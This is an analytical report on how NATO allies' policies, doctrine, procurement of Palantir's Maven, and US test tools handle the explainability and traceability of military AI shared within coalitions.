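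The Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is firmer. Its first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and can check at both stages whether a design complies.

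The directive covers weapon systems, so it would probably apply to a detector inside a missile's targeting system, but not to the same detector if it only helped an intelligence analyst read drone images. The directive's best-known requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

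Britain's main text is JSP 936, a set of internal rules on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It implements five principles from 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the design explicitly include the means of achieving this. An assessor can look for those means in the design documents, but whether people understand a system "appropriately" remains a matter of judgement.

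JSP 936 could also help with systems supplied by partners. If Britain were country B, its project team would have to show how British analysts would understand country A's detector, which would give the team a reason to press A for information. Because the rule binds the recipient, it does not need A's agreement, but it cannot force A to answer.

Australia's best-known text, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), is a technical report by its defence scientists, not official policy. It groups the ethical issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and gives project teams a checklist and a risk matrix. A team can complete the checklist without showing that users understand the system.

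Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy makes ethics, safety and trust one of its lines of effort but sets no test for explanations. Canada's civil rules are stricter, because a federal directive on automated decision-making requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a system reached an administrative decision about them. The directive exempts national security systems, so someone denied a benefit has a clearer right to an explanation than a Canadian officer using an ally's detector.

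The French defence ministry's 2019 report on AI rests on three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the continuing responsibility of commanders. The principles do not mention explanations, though a commander may need them to exercise that control. Germany has also focused on control. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to press for an international ban.

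In 2025, the European Defence Agency published a non-binding white paper on trustworthy military AI that recommends shared terms and methods. The EU's AI Act imposes transparency duties on some civilian systems, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The widest agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, but under it, endorsing states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent to, and auditable by, "their relevant defense personnel". A coalition member can therefore satisfy the declaration by opening its records to its own inspectors, without giving its partners' analysts any access.

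| Document | Date | Duty on explanation or tracing | Who is bound | Can anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French defence ministry report | 2019 | None among its three principles | French defence ministry | No |
| US ethical principles | 2020 | Relevant personnel understand the technology appropriately, and can audit methods, data sources and documentation | US Department of Defense | Partly: an auditor can ask for the documents |
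| NATO AI strategy | 2021, revised 2024 | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | NATO and its members, politically | Not without an agreed standard |
| Australian method for ethical AI | 2021 | Project teams consider traceability and trust | Nobody | Only whether a team used the checklist |
| German coalition agreement | 2021 | None; rejects lethal weapons wholly without human control | The government of the time, politically | No |
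| Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised 2023 | Trained operators readily understand the interface, and relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology and data sources | US Department of Defense, for weapon systems | Yes, by testing trained operators and reviewing the design |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Each state's own personnel can audit methods, data sources and documentation | Endorsing states, politically | Only by the state itself |
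| Canadian defence AI strategy | 2024 | General commitment to ethics, safety and trust | Canadian defence department and forces | No |
| JSP 936 | 2024 | Relevant individuals understand systems and outputs, through means built into the design | UK Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through contracts | Partly: the design must include the means |
| European Defence Agency white paper | 2025 | Recommends common terms and methods | Nobody | No |
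| Department of War AI strategy | January 2026 | None | US Department of War | No |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | None; systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | US military, intelligence and other national security agencies | Agencies can test the four aims, but these do not include explanation |

A duty that B could enforce might require A to show that trained analysts who see the detector's explanations reject at least 6 of every 10 wrong flags and no more than 5 of every 90 right ones. A and B could disagree about whether those are the right numbers, but they could run the test and agree on the result. None of these texts sets a threshold of that kind. A general policy has to cover everything from payroll software to missiles, so it may be reasonable to leave the numbers to each project, but somebody then has to set them.

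### How far the American principles reached projects

In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, developed from its ethical principles, and in 2022 it adopted a plan to implement them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the results in October 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that staff should follow them.

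NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so a survey of ten officials cannot show how common these gaps are. Some of the ten projects were also at an early stage.

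In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), so about 55 per cent were complete. The department had aimed to complete 56 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2024, in September 2024. It must therefore have missed its target before the present administration took office, so the new policy is not the only cause of the delay. The department also counted completed tasks without measuring whether they had made its AI more responsible. In February 2026, only three of the ten posts in the division that supports the work were filled.

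### The US changes of 2026

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, includes a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". It concerns what companies build into their models and the conditions they place on their use, whereas responsibility in the 2020 principles meant that people used judgement and care and remained answerable for what AI did. Under the strategy, the department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and use models free of company policies that could limit lawful military uses.

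Hegseth told officials to make objectivity a main criterion for buying models, and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). That language would let the department use a model for anything the law allows, including lawful uses that some AI companies forbid.

The clause neither requires nor forbids explanations, but it could remove one way of getting them. If a company allowed its model to help choose targets only when a person had reviewed the reasons for each target, the department would probably see that condition as a limit on lawful use. Allies might also disagree about what is lawful. Most NATO members have ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out detailed rules on attacks, but the United States has not.

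The strategy does not require AI systems to be explainable or traceable. The word "interpretable" appears once, in a description of a project to deter adversaries "with interpretable results", and does not refer to explaining a model. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles by name, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The requirement for explainable technology in Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

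President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, along with its associated guidance. Its section on assurance has four main aims, which it defines as follows:

- **Reliability:** performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones.
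- **Steerability:** shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues set objectives.
- **Controllability:** monitoring a system's operation and outcomes and correcting it when necessary.

A's launcher detector could meet all four qualities without giving B's analyst a reason for any flag. Controllability comes closest to traceability because monitoring usually involves keeping records, but an operator could monitor a system and switch it off without storing enough data to reconstruct a mistaken strike. To make a model steerable, engineers might study its internals, but they can also shape it through training without understanding how it works. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on the same four qualities, whereas DARPA had once run a programme devoted to explanation.

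The text keeps some safeguards that matter to users. Agencies must test and validate their systems, and commanders remain accountable for protecting constitutional rights and civil liberties. Trump also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and a classified annex within 90 days. Either could include explanation requirements that the public text lacks.

### The overdue directive and the Senate's draft

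NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due by 3 September 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as pending. No public sign of it had appeared by early December, which suggests that the department missed the deadline, although it may have finished the update without publishing it. The 2023 text, which requires explainable technology, remains the latest public version.

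The department has meanwhile set short deadlines for expanding its use of autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planned command for unmanned forces is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The command's staff may have to write training and procedures before they know what the revised directive will require.

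Congress could make some of these duties harder to waive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also have to keep "records of target selection data and logic". The data would help an inquiry reconstruct what happened, but "logic" is harder to interpret. In a system of readable rules, it could mean the rules that led to the choice. For a neural network, the department might argue that storing the weights was enough, although no investigator could read the reason for a strike from them.

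The draft is generally favourable to autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize" its use of them. It would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Another bill before the U.S. Congress defines the 2020 ethical principles as those in effect on 1 January 2025, before Trump's second term began. The department therefore could not change the bill's meaning by rewriting the principles.

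### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model gives up an advantage. He wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. His strategy accepts that haste brings risks but holds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Trump's memorandum adds that competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight. An ally that held back would therefore face enemies already using these systems.

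The experiments on explanations partly support this argument, because adding an explanation to an AI output did not improve decisions on average. Suppose A's detector wrongly flags ten vehicles in every hundred and a newer model wrongly flags four. To do as well with the old model, B's analyst would need explanations that exposed six of the ten errors without leading the analyst to reject any correct flags. If the newer model is better in B's terrain, waiting for a perfect explanation of the old one could lead to deaths.

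It is hard to tell whether an updated model is better. Each update can change where the model fails, so B's analysts may have to relearn its weaknesses every few months. Hegseth wants to learn from rapid experiments in the field, which could help if someone later establishes what each flagged vehicle was. But he also wants to decide which systems to fund using figures on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage figures can mislead, because an analyst who relies too much on the detector would make it look successful.

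Explanations also do not always cause much delay. An automatically generated heat map adds little time, and a standard table of a model's common errors could accompany each release. Human review takes longer, both before the model goes into service and when an analyst stops to study a map.

### Buying from a supplier with different rules

The Estonian think tank ICDS (November 2026) argued that European governments assumed the United States would keep to the allies' shared principles, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would continue to comply with them. In its view, the United States has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. ICDS wants European allies to develop military AI, including advanced models, that they can use without American help.

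The two American texts support the claim about policy, but they do not show that any system sold to Europe has become harder to explain. ICDS's argument does not depend on such a case. Neither text renounces NATO's principles. The January strategy promises to draw on the "access, capabilities, investments, and insights" of allies, but it gives them no say over how the United States builds or explains its systems.

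Even in 2023, before American policy changed, a British or French buyer who relied only on the common principles would have had little to enforce. NATO's principle left each country to decide what was understandable, and the Pentagon was behind on its own plan. Buyers can no longer expect American policy to move in the same direction, so they have more reason to put their requirements in the contract.

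NSPM-11 directs US agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An ally using an American detector could want the same protection against changes by the United States, but the memorandum does not provide it.

European models would reduce the dependence on Washington but would not solve the coalition problem. If France supplied a detector to Estonia, Estonia would still be using a partner's system, and France might still refuse to release the training images. Estonia would still need to negotiate, though it might find this easier with a government that shares its view of regulation.

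### Whose threshold for force applies

Two allies can agree completely on what counts as a good explanation, and both be sure that a vehicle is a launcher, yet have different rules on whether a machine may attack it without a person's approval. Oktenli argues that NATO has made its equipment work together without settling which country's threshold for force applies when allies share a system.

In Oktenli's example, one ally requires a person to authorise each attack. Another lets a machine attack on its own inside an area approved in advance, while a third treats the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. If the allies link their sensors, network and weapons in one chain, a strike could happen under the most permissive rule and commit the others to something their own rules forbid. NATO's principles require AI to be lawful and accountable, but they do not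 rank these national rules.

Responsibility is just as unclear. It could lie with the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensor data identified the target, or the commander whose network settings determined the threshold. In the launcher case, A supplied the flag, so an inquiry might focus on A even if C's aircraft made the strike. An explanation of why the detector labelled the vehicle would not show whose permission was needed.

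Oktenli argues that a coalition cannot leave such decisions to its commander during an operation, because these systems are designed to act faster than a commander can deliberate. Oktenli therefore proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the forces use a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold and record which one it used. Allies would use exercises to rehearse what happens when they disagree.

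With those settings, the ally that requires a person to authorise each attack would set the rule for everyone in the chain. That would keep B from taking part in an attack that its own rules forbid, but C's troops could be left under fire while they waited for an officer in another country to approve the response. States may also be reluctant to declare their exact thresholds, because an enemy who obtained them would know what it could do without provoking an attack. The coalition might need separate settings for self-defence, and its members would have to agree on what self-defence covers.

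The proposed log would show which rule allowed a strike. The detector's output and version would also have to be recorded, because a strike can follow the correct rule and still hit a crane truck. Oktenli describes the problem as increasingly foreseeable but not yet a crisis, and gives no example of allies clashing over an autonomous strike.

### What doctrine tells commanders

Policy sets out what kind of AI a ministry should develop or buy, while doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, is for the people who use the AI. NATO's joint publications and national manuals would be a natural place for any instruction that commanders routinely ask for explanations.

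NATO's joint targeting doctrine gives commanders several points at which they could ask why an AI system proposed a target. Planned targeting is a six-phase cycle that runs from setting objectives to assessing the results, and staff develop and check targets before the commander approves them. For a mobile launcher, forces follow a shorter process in which they find the target, fix its position, track it, decide what to do, attack and assess the effect. An analyst working at the start of this process could still stop it if a heat map showed that the AI system had responded to nearby trees instead of a launcher. The shorter process requires forces to identify the target but has no separate step for asking why an AI system proposed it.

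NATO's system for grading intelligence is another possible route to explainability. Analysts grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. A source with a good record might receive a B, "usually reliable", while an F means that analysts cannot judge the source's reliability. A report that other sources confirm receives a 1, and one that is possibly true receives a 3.

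If B's force had used the detector for a year and found it usually right, the analyst might grade a new flag B3. If a second drone independently confirmed the launcher, the grade would rise to B1. On the detector's first day with B's force, the letter might have to be F, however convincing the heat map looked. A good track record and a second source both improve the grade. A heat map could influence the number, but the analyst can complete the grade without one.

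The 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual gives commanders a more direct reason to question an AI system's output, because it requires them to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. If an on-screen explanation shows that the system's label for an object depended on trees in the image, a commander who knows this can hardly ignore it.

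None of these procedures specifically directs a commander to seek an explanation of an AI output. Much of this guidance predates the language models that NATO can now connect to Maven, and was written when a human analyst could reasonably be expected to answer questions about a report. An officer could adapt it with a short local instruction requiring the analyst, for instance, to state whether a flag came from an AI system, which version produced it, what the explanation showed and whether another source agreed. C's commander would then know that the doubtful heat map existed, even if A's rules prevented the analyst from forwarding it.

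## Procurement records and systems in use

A force that wants more than a loosely worded principle can write its own explainability requirements into a contract or an acceptance test. The public record of NATO's Maven Smart System covers speed, security and control of data in some detail, but includes no requirement that the system explain its outputs. Poland's new contract for the same software appears similar, based on public information. The clearest sign that research on explanations has reached a defence ministry is in the United States, where the research led to software for testing AI models.

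### How NATO bought Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after formally identifying the need, and did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. The purchase was sole-source, meaning that NATO did not seek competing bids. In *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, Rozouvan quotes a representative of SHAPE, the headquarters that runs NATO's operations, as saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations".

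With only one supplier, nobody had to write down how much weight explanations would carry. A competition would have required NATO to tell bidders how it would compare their products, and a rival could have tried to win by offering better explanations. A track record in nine countries is still a reasonable basis for buying software, though the representative gave no error rates.

Maven mainly brings data from classified and public sources into a single searchable database, so a planner can look up a unit's supplies or an enemy position without searching several incompatible systems. It grew out of image-recognition software that an American intelligence agency still runs separately. Janes quotes a NATO press release from April 2025 that lists language models and other machine learning among Maven's tools, and "intelligence fusion and targeting" among its uses. In July 2026 the Ukrainian outlet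 24 Kanal relayed a report in The Times that NATO was using Maven to track Russian forces (*НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*).

In the launcher case, a system like this could use the output of Country A's detector. After the detector flags the vehicle, a language model combines the flag with a radio intercept and a patrol report into one sentence: "A launcher is probably at the crossroads." A commander might want to know why the detector chose its label and why the language model wrote "probably". A heat map could help explain only the detector's label.

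### What NATO's acceptance covered

NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at the 2025 CWIX trial but not to test it officially. An official told Rozouvan that the reasons were technical. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* describes Maven's use in the large exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025 as a crucial step towards full capability. In STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026, staff used it to write parts of the exercise and to generate the opposing force's responses.

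Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Four days later, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, the acting chief operating officer of NATO's technology agency wrote to SHAPE that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that uses it. NATO has not published those requirements, and the letter does not establish whether they included explanations.

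Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that users built more than 50 applications on the platform during 2025, and that Colonel David, its director, says it complies with NATO's labelling standards. David's team obtained authority to run Maven on NATO's secure network in under six months, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, and full security accreditation followed in June. David said that this allowed NATO to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The accreditation board does not assess the quality of Maven's answers, though a staff officer could easily take David's statement as a judgement on it.

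NATO named Mistral AI and Meta as suppliers of language models but did not give the versions, which matter because test results for one version may not hold for the next. David says that the system runs on NATO servers in NATO data centres. If the models' weights are stored there too, NATO's engineers could inspect the models' internal activity.

An acceptance test for explanations could be simple. NATO could give 20 staff officers 30 model-written summaries, six of which contain planted serious errors. It could require the officers, on average, to catch at least five of the errors and accept at least 22 of the 24 sound summaries. Running the test with and without explanations would show whether the explanations made a difference. NATO may have run a similar test in its exercises, but the published accounts contain no such result.

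### Records of sources and reasons for outputs

Public accounts of what Maven shows its users mostly concern data. SIGNAL Media credits the platform with built-in transparency and accountability. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, its AI chief, gave the example of restrictions that stay attached to an image, and Fiona Bradley of Palantir stressed that NATO owns the software and its own staff operate it. Neither described what appears beside a language model's answer. Users might see links to source documents or a confidence figure, but AFCEA notes that details of Maven's capabilities remain largely undisclosed.

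Two kinds of record support traceability. A log shows who did what, when and with which software version. Data lineage shows where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. The table compares these with two other things a user might see in the launcher case.

| What the system provides | What B's staff could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Who approved the report at 14:26, and which version of the detector was running | Why the detector chose "launcher" |
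| Data lineage | Which drone image and radio intercept went into the summary | How much each one influenced the wording |
| Link to a source document | Whether a patrol really reported a long tube | Whether the model ignored a second patrol that saw a crane |
| Heat map | Which part of the image mattered to the detector | Who saw the map and what they did about it |

Lineage can improve a decision even without an explanation. Suppose B's analyst finds two reports of a launcher at the crossroads, one from country A and one from country C. They appear to confirm each other independently, which would justify the highest credibility grade under NATO's intelligence system. If the lineage shows that both rest on the same drone image, the second report does not corroborate the first. A heat map would not reveal this, because it would look equally convincing in both reports.

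A good log can also identify the image, model version and settings that an inquiry would need to generate an explanation later. Lubecke says Maven's development now takes days or weeks instead of years, so NATO would have to store many versions. David says NATO controls all the updates, so it should at least be able to decide what to keep.

### A workbench, "not a black box"

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) comes close to claiming that Maven is explainable. It contrasts Maven with a "black box" and calls it a digital backbone and everyday workbench for the teams that design exercises. Maven drafts a storyline and a list of events, such as a cyber-attack on a port, which planners then edit and reuse. During the exercise, it can also suggest what the opposing force might do next.

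The contrast is about who controls the product. Planners can rewrite every event, so they make the final decision. But they could also rewrite text from a model that nobody understands, and the article describes no feature that shows why the software proposed one event over another.

Two of NATO's training centres are preparing a plan to compare the old and new ways of working. The candidate measures are the time needed to build the list of events, the number of versions planners can produce, response time during the exercise, the reduction in staff workload and how often planners reuse material. All five could improve while planners became less careful. If an exercise needed 60 events, writing them by hand at ten minutes each would take ten hours, and checking the software's drafts at three minutes each would take three hours. Accepting the drafts unread would take almost no time, so it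 would score best for speed.

NATO Allied Command Transformation plans to have exercise planners and specialists review whether the events are relevant and the opponent's actions are credible, and the centres will refine how staff review and approve what the software writes. This makes sense for a fictional scenario, because an invented attack on a port has no correct answer and an implausible one only wastes exercise time. The centres could still learn about over-reliance by adding a few flawed events to the drafts, such as a ship that crosses the Baltic in 20 minutes, and counting how many the planners catch.

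These measures apply only to designing and running exercises, and NATO may have others for judging Maven when it helps to find targets. People who use Maven in operations may also be under far more pressure. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That pace would make explanations a heavy load for a small staff but would not rule them out. Spending two minutes on an explanation for each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of staff time, which a team of five could fit into a day.

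### Buyers who ask for control

On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a contract for Maven worth about $300 million, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) and other news reports. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026) reports that the five-year term will start when Poland's cyber command implements the system. The defence ministry says that Polish intelligence services vetted the software, that the data will stay on military infrastructure and that the supplier cannot shut the system down remotely. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes a ministry statement that Palantir will have no access to the data or the encryption keys.

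These are serious protections, but they only determine who controls the system. An officer in Warsaw could have sole control and still not know why the system recommended one course of action over another. Shutting Palantir out also means the company will not learn where its software fails in Polish use unless Polish staff collect the errors and report them.

Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) describes interoperability with NATO's systems as a key reason for Poland's choice. NATO's purchase may therefore influence what its members buy. If NATO had published a strong explainability requirement for Maven, Poland could have copied it with little effort.

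Public criticism of these purchases has mostly been about dependence on the United States. One Polish critic objected to relying on technology from outside Europe, and another feared for the prospects of European alternatives. The Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. The French army is testing its own command system, Arcadia, and its deputy chief of staff asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". Palantir has responded that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that the German armed forces are doing without the software anyway. Protesters in Poland also asked for an independent audit, which could have examined how accurate the outputs were and whether officers could understand them. Vetting by the intelligence services is more likely to look for spying and sabotage.

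The Pentagon had a similar worry about an American supplier, Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

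In that case the buyer wanted assurance about the supplier's power over the model. Better explanations of Claude's outputs would not have provided it, since a model whose outputs are well explained today can behave differently after an update. Control and explanation support each other in one respect, because a buyer that decides when updates arrive can keep using the version whose faults its analysts have learned.

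### What unpublished contracts could contain

A defence contract can run to hundreds of pages, but the public usually sees only a press release. The release on Poland's purchase gives the price, the duration and some terms on data. The release on NATO's purchase does not even give the price. Neither states a required error rate or a requirement for explanations, but this does not show that the buyers are indifferent to either.

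The undisclosed terms could be stronger or weaker than the public ones. Money.pl's *MON podpisał tajną umowę z Palantirem. Media ujawniły szczegóły* (2026) reports that Poland and Palantir had signed a confidentiality agreement two years earlier, in which each side said it was ready to share confidential information with the other. Polish engineers may therefore know much about how Maven produces its outputs that they cannot discuss. What officials publicise still suggests their priorities. Facing protests, the Polish ministry stressed data, keys and remote access, and it would have had good reason to mention strong explanations if it had secured them.

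People who can read the requirements are a better source than press releases. The US audit described earlier is useful because the auditors asked officials about their own projects. But their questions were about the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which cover more than explanation, so even this evidence is indirect.

Purchases by NATO, Poland and the United States do not show what other allies demand. Britain is a likely place to find a counter-example, a tender that sets a pass mark for explanations, because JSP 936 applies to suppliers through their contracts and a tender could make its duty of "understanding" testable. One such tender would prove that the idea had reached a contract, regardless of what NATO did with Maven. Australia, Canada, France and Germany may also have their own terms. The AUKUS partners have flown shared algorithms on patrol aircraft, but their announcements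 are not test reports and do not establish whether crews received explanations or found them useful.

### American test rules

The US military has more detailed public guidance on testing AI than on explaining it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a US Navy officer's study of how the American services buy AI, starts from a 2023 Government Accountability Office finding that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The air force has written a careful guidebook with MIT that covers a project from the initial problem to the contract, but it is informal and offices use it inconsistently.

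A 2024 Pentagon manual, DoDM 5000.101, is firmer, requiring the government to test a model on data "independent of the contractor's training data". This guards against accepting a model that has only memorised its examples. The manual also uses Data Cards, which describe a dataset. Courtney treats these and Model Cards, which describe a model, as the documents most in need of a common standard. If A gave B such cards for its detector, B would learn something about the data used to train the detector and what A had designed it to do, but not why it flagged one particular vehicle.

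Courtney points out that cards help less when services label data differently. One service might label any truck with a tube a "launcher", while another uses the word only for a vehicle with a missile loaded. A detector trained on the first service's images would appear to make many mistakes on the second's. Testers would have to relabel the images before they could tell a real fault from a difference in definitions. Two countries that label data differently would have the same problem.

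Pentagon testers also use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that use test evidence to show that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. An experiment showing that analysts catch more errors with a heat map could form part of that evidence. But each service decides how large a sample it needs and which statistical methods it accepts. In Courtney's example, the air force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The navy does not even have to read the air force's case. If two services of one country do not accept each other's evidence, an ally can hardly expect its tests to count automatically.

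Guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) comes closer to the purpose of explanations. Its 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, list explainable AI as a topic in its assurance work. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) sets out four frameworks, for testing the model, its integration into a larger system, its performance in realistic missions and its effect on people. The last framework covers whether a system helps its users to "make informed decisions". This gives testers good reason to compare analysts with and without an explanation, although the framework does not oblige projects to do so.

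In Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, lawyers who advise defence contractors expect the Pentagon, under its newer purchasing rules, to favour suppliers that deliver new models quickly and accept any lawful use. They also expect more demand for logs and for traceability of decisions made with AI, partly because the department wants to pass a financial audit. That would improve records, but the records would not necessarily explain why a system produced a given output. The rules also press suppliers to document their interfaces well enough for other companies to connect to them, which could let an outside team attach its own tools for testing or explanation.

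Time is another obstacle. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of release, but security approval alone routinely takes three to six months, according to Courtney. Automated tests of heat maps could fit into 30 days, but it would be much harder to recruit analysts, train them and measure their decisions for every new model.

### DARPA's software in the Pentagon's test kit

DARPA planned from the start to produce a library of software that others could refine for defence or commercial use, according to its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The American company Kitware, which took part in the programme, built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) in a one-year follow-on project. The toolkit then became part of a set of software tools that the Pentagon is developing to test AI models, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024).

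XAITK makes saliency maps. The methods in OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* do this by covering up parts of an image, so B could use them on a working copy of A's detector. A reasonable map of one image may need 1,000 or more runs of the model. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per run, 1,000 runs would take 20 seconds for one vehicle, or 100 minutes for 300 vehicles on one computer. That delay is more manageable for a tester than for an analyst working just before a convoy leaves.

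Kitware pairs XAITK with a second toolkit that alters images as a real sensor might, and it is exploring how to use saliency maps to explain the resulting failures. For example, a tester could blur 500 pictures of launchers and find that the saliency maps now highlight the trees instead of the launch tube. The tester could then warn users in the test report not to rely on the detector in haze. B's analyst would benefit from the explanation without seeing a saliency map, and A might find the warning easier to release than the images behind it.

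The toolkit has moved from research to a defence ministry. DARPA set out to help the people who use AI systems, but the toolkit now helps the people who test them. Testers have time to look at many maps and can check them against known answers, so they avoid some of the problems that analysts had in the experiments. The limits of the pixel tests still apply, however.

The sums are small. Kitware announced an earlier Pentagon contract worth $1.7 million, and in November 2024 it received $2.2 million for another year's work on both toolkits, slightly more than DARPA had expected to pay a single research team. The company said at the time that the work would help bring the tools into more operational settings and increase their use across the department, which suggests they were not yet widely used. Kitware has an interest in the product and gives no figures for how many programmes have adopted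 it.

DARPA's *Soar Technology Inc Success Report* describes a project that uses explainable AI to help veterans move into civilian jobs. A veteran who asks why the software suggested a career in logistics can take a week to consider the answer and discuss it with an adviser, so success there would be weak evidence that explainable AI helps with two-minute decisions on a launcher.

### The US–UK alliance's prototypes

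Defence researchers rate how close a technology is to use on a scale of readiness levels, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Level 4 means the parts work together in a laboratory. The final report of DAIS ITA places its work related to explanation between levels 1 and 4.

| Work | Purpose | Level | State at the end of the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on saliency metrics | Find out whether scores for heat maps are consistent | 1 | First experiments complete |
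| Rationale graphs | Show the facts and steps behind a conclusion in simple English | 3 | Basic functions working |
| Selective Relevance | Highlight what mattered to a model in live video and sound | 3–4 | Open-source, and working with several video networks |
| Neural networks with written rules | Recognise patterns such as an attack made up of several events | 3–4 | Demonstrated on video and audio |
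| FastLAS | Learn readable rules from examples | 4 | Tested in the laboratory and open-source |

Selective Relevance is an example of what the researchers had in mind for operators. In a video of an explosion, it distinguished the parts that mattered because of their motion, such as the origin of the blast and the front of the debris cloud, from those that mattered because of their appearance. It ran in real time on a small processor near the sensor. The researchers thought live highlighting would be most useful while an operator was getting to know a new system. An operator who has just received a partner's detector is in that position.

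An earlier version of the rationale graph software was tested with soldiers from two countries, which is rare. It helped coalition planners exchange the reasoning behind their parts of a plan. In the experiment, soldiers representing a brigade split between the United States and Britain used it, and it seemed to help them notice conflicting assumptions. DAIS ITA calls this evidence "anecdotal". The graphs also recorded people's reasons for their plans, which is a different task from explaining a neural network's output to an ally.

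One entry in the final report describes FastLAS, the most advanced prototype, as ready to deploy in a real environment, but another says it would need hardening for military use. Both may be right, because software can work reliably in a laboratory and still fail on a network that an enemy is jamming. The alliance also recommended uncertainty estimates for coalition users, but researchers had tested the first methods on simulated and academic data and still needed suitable military datasets.

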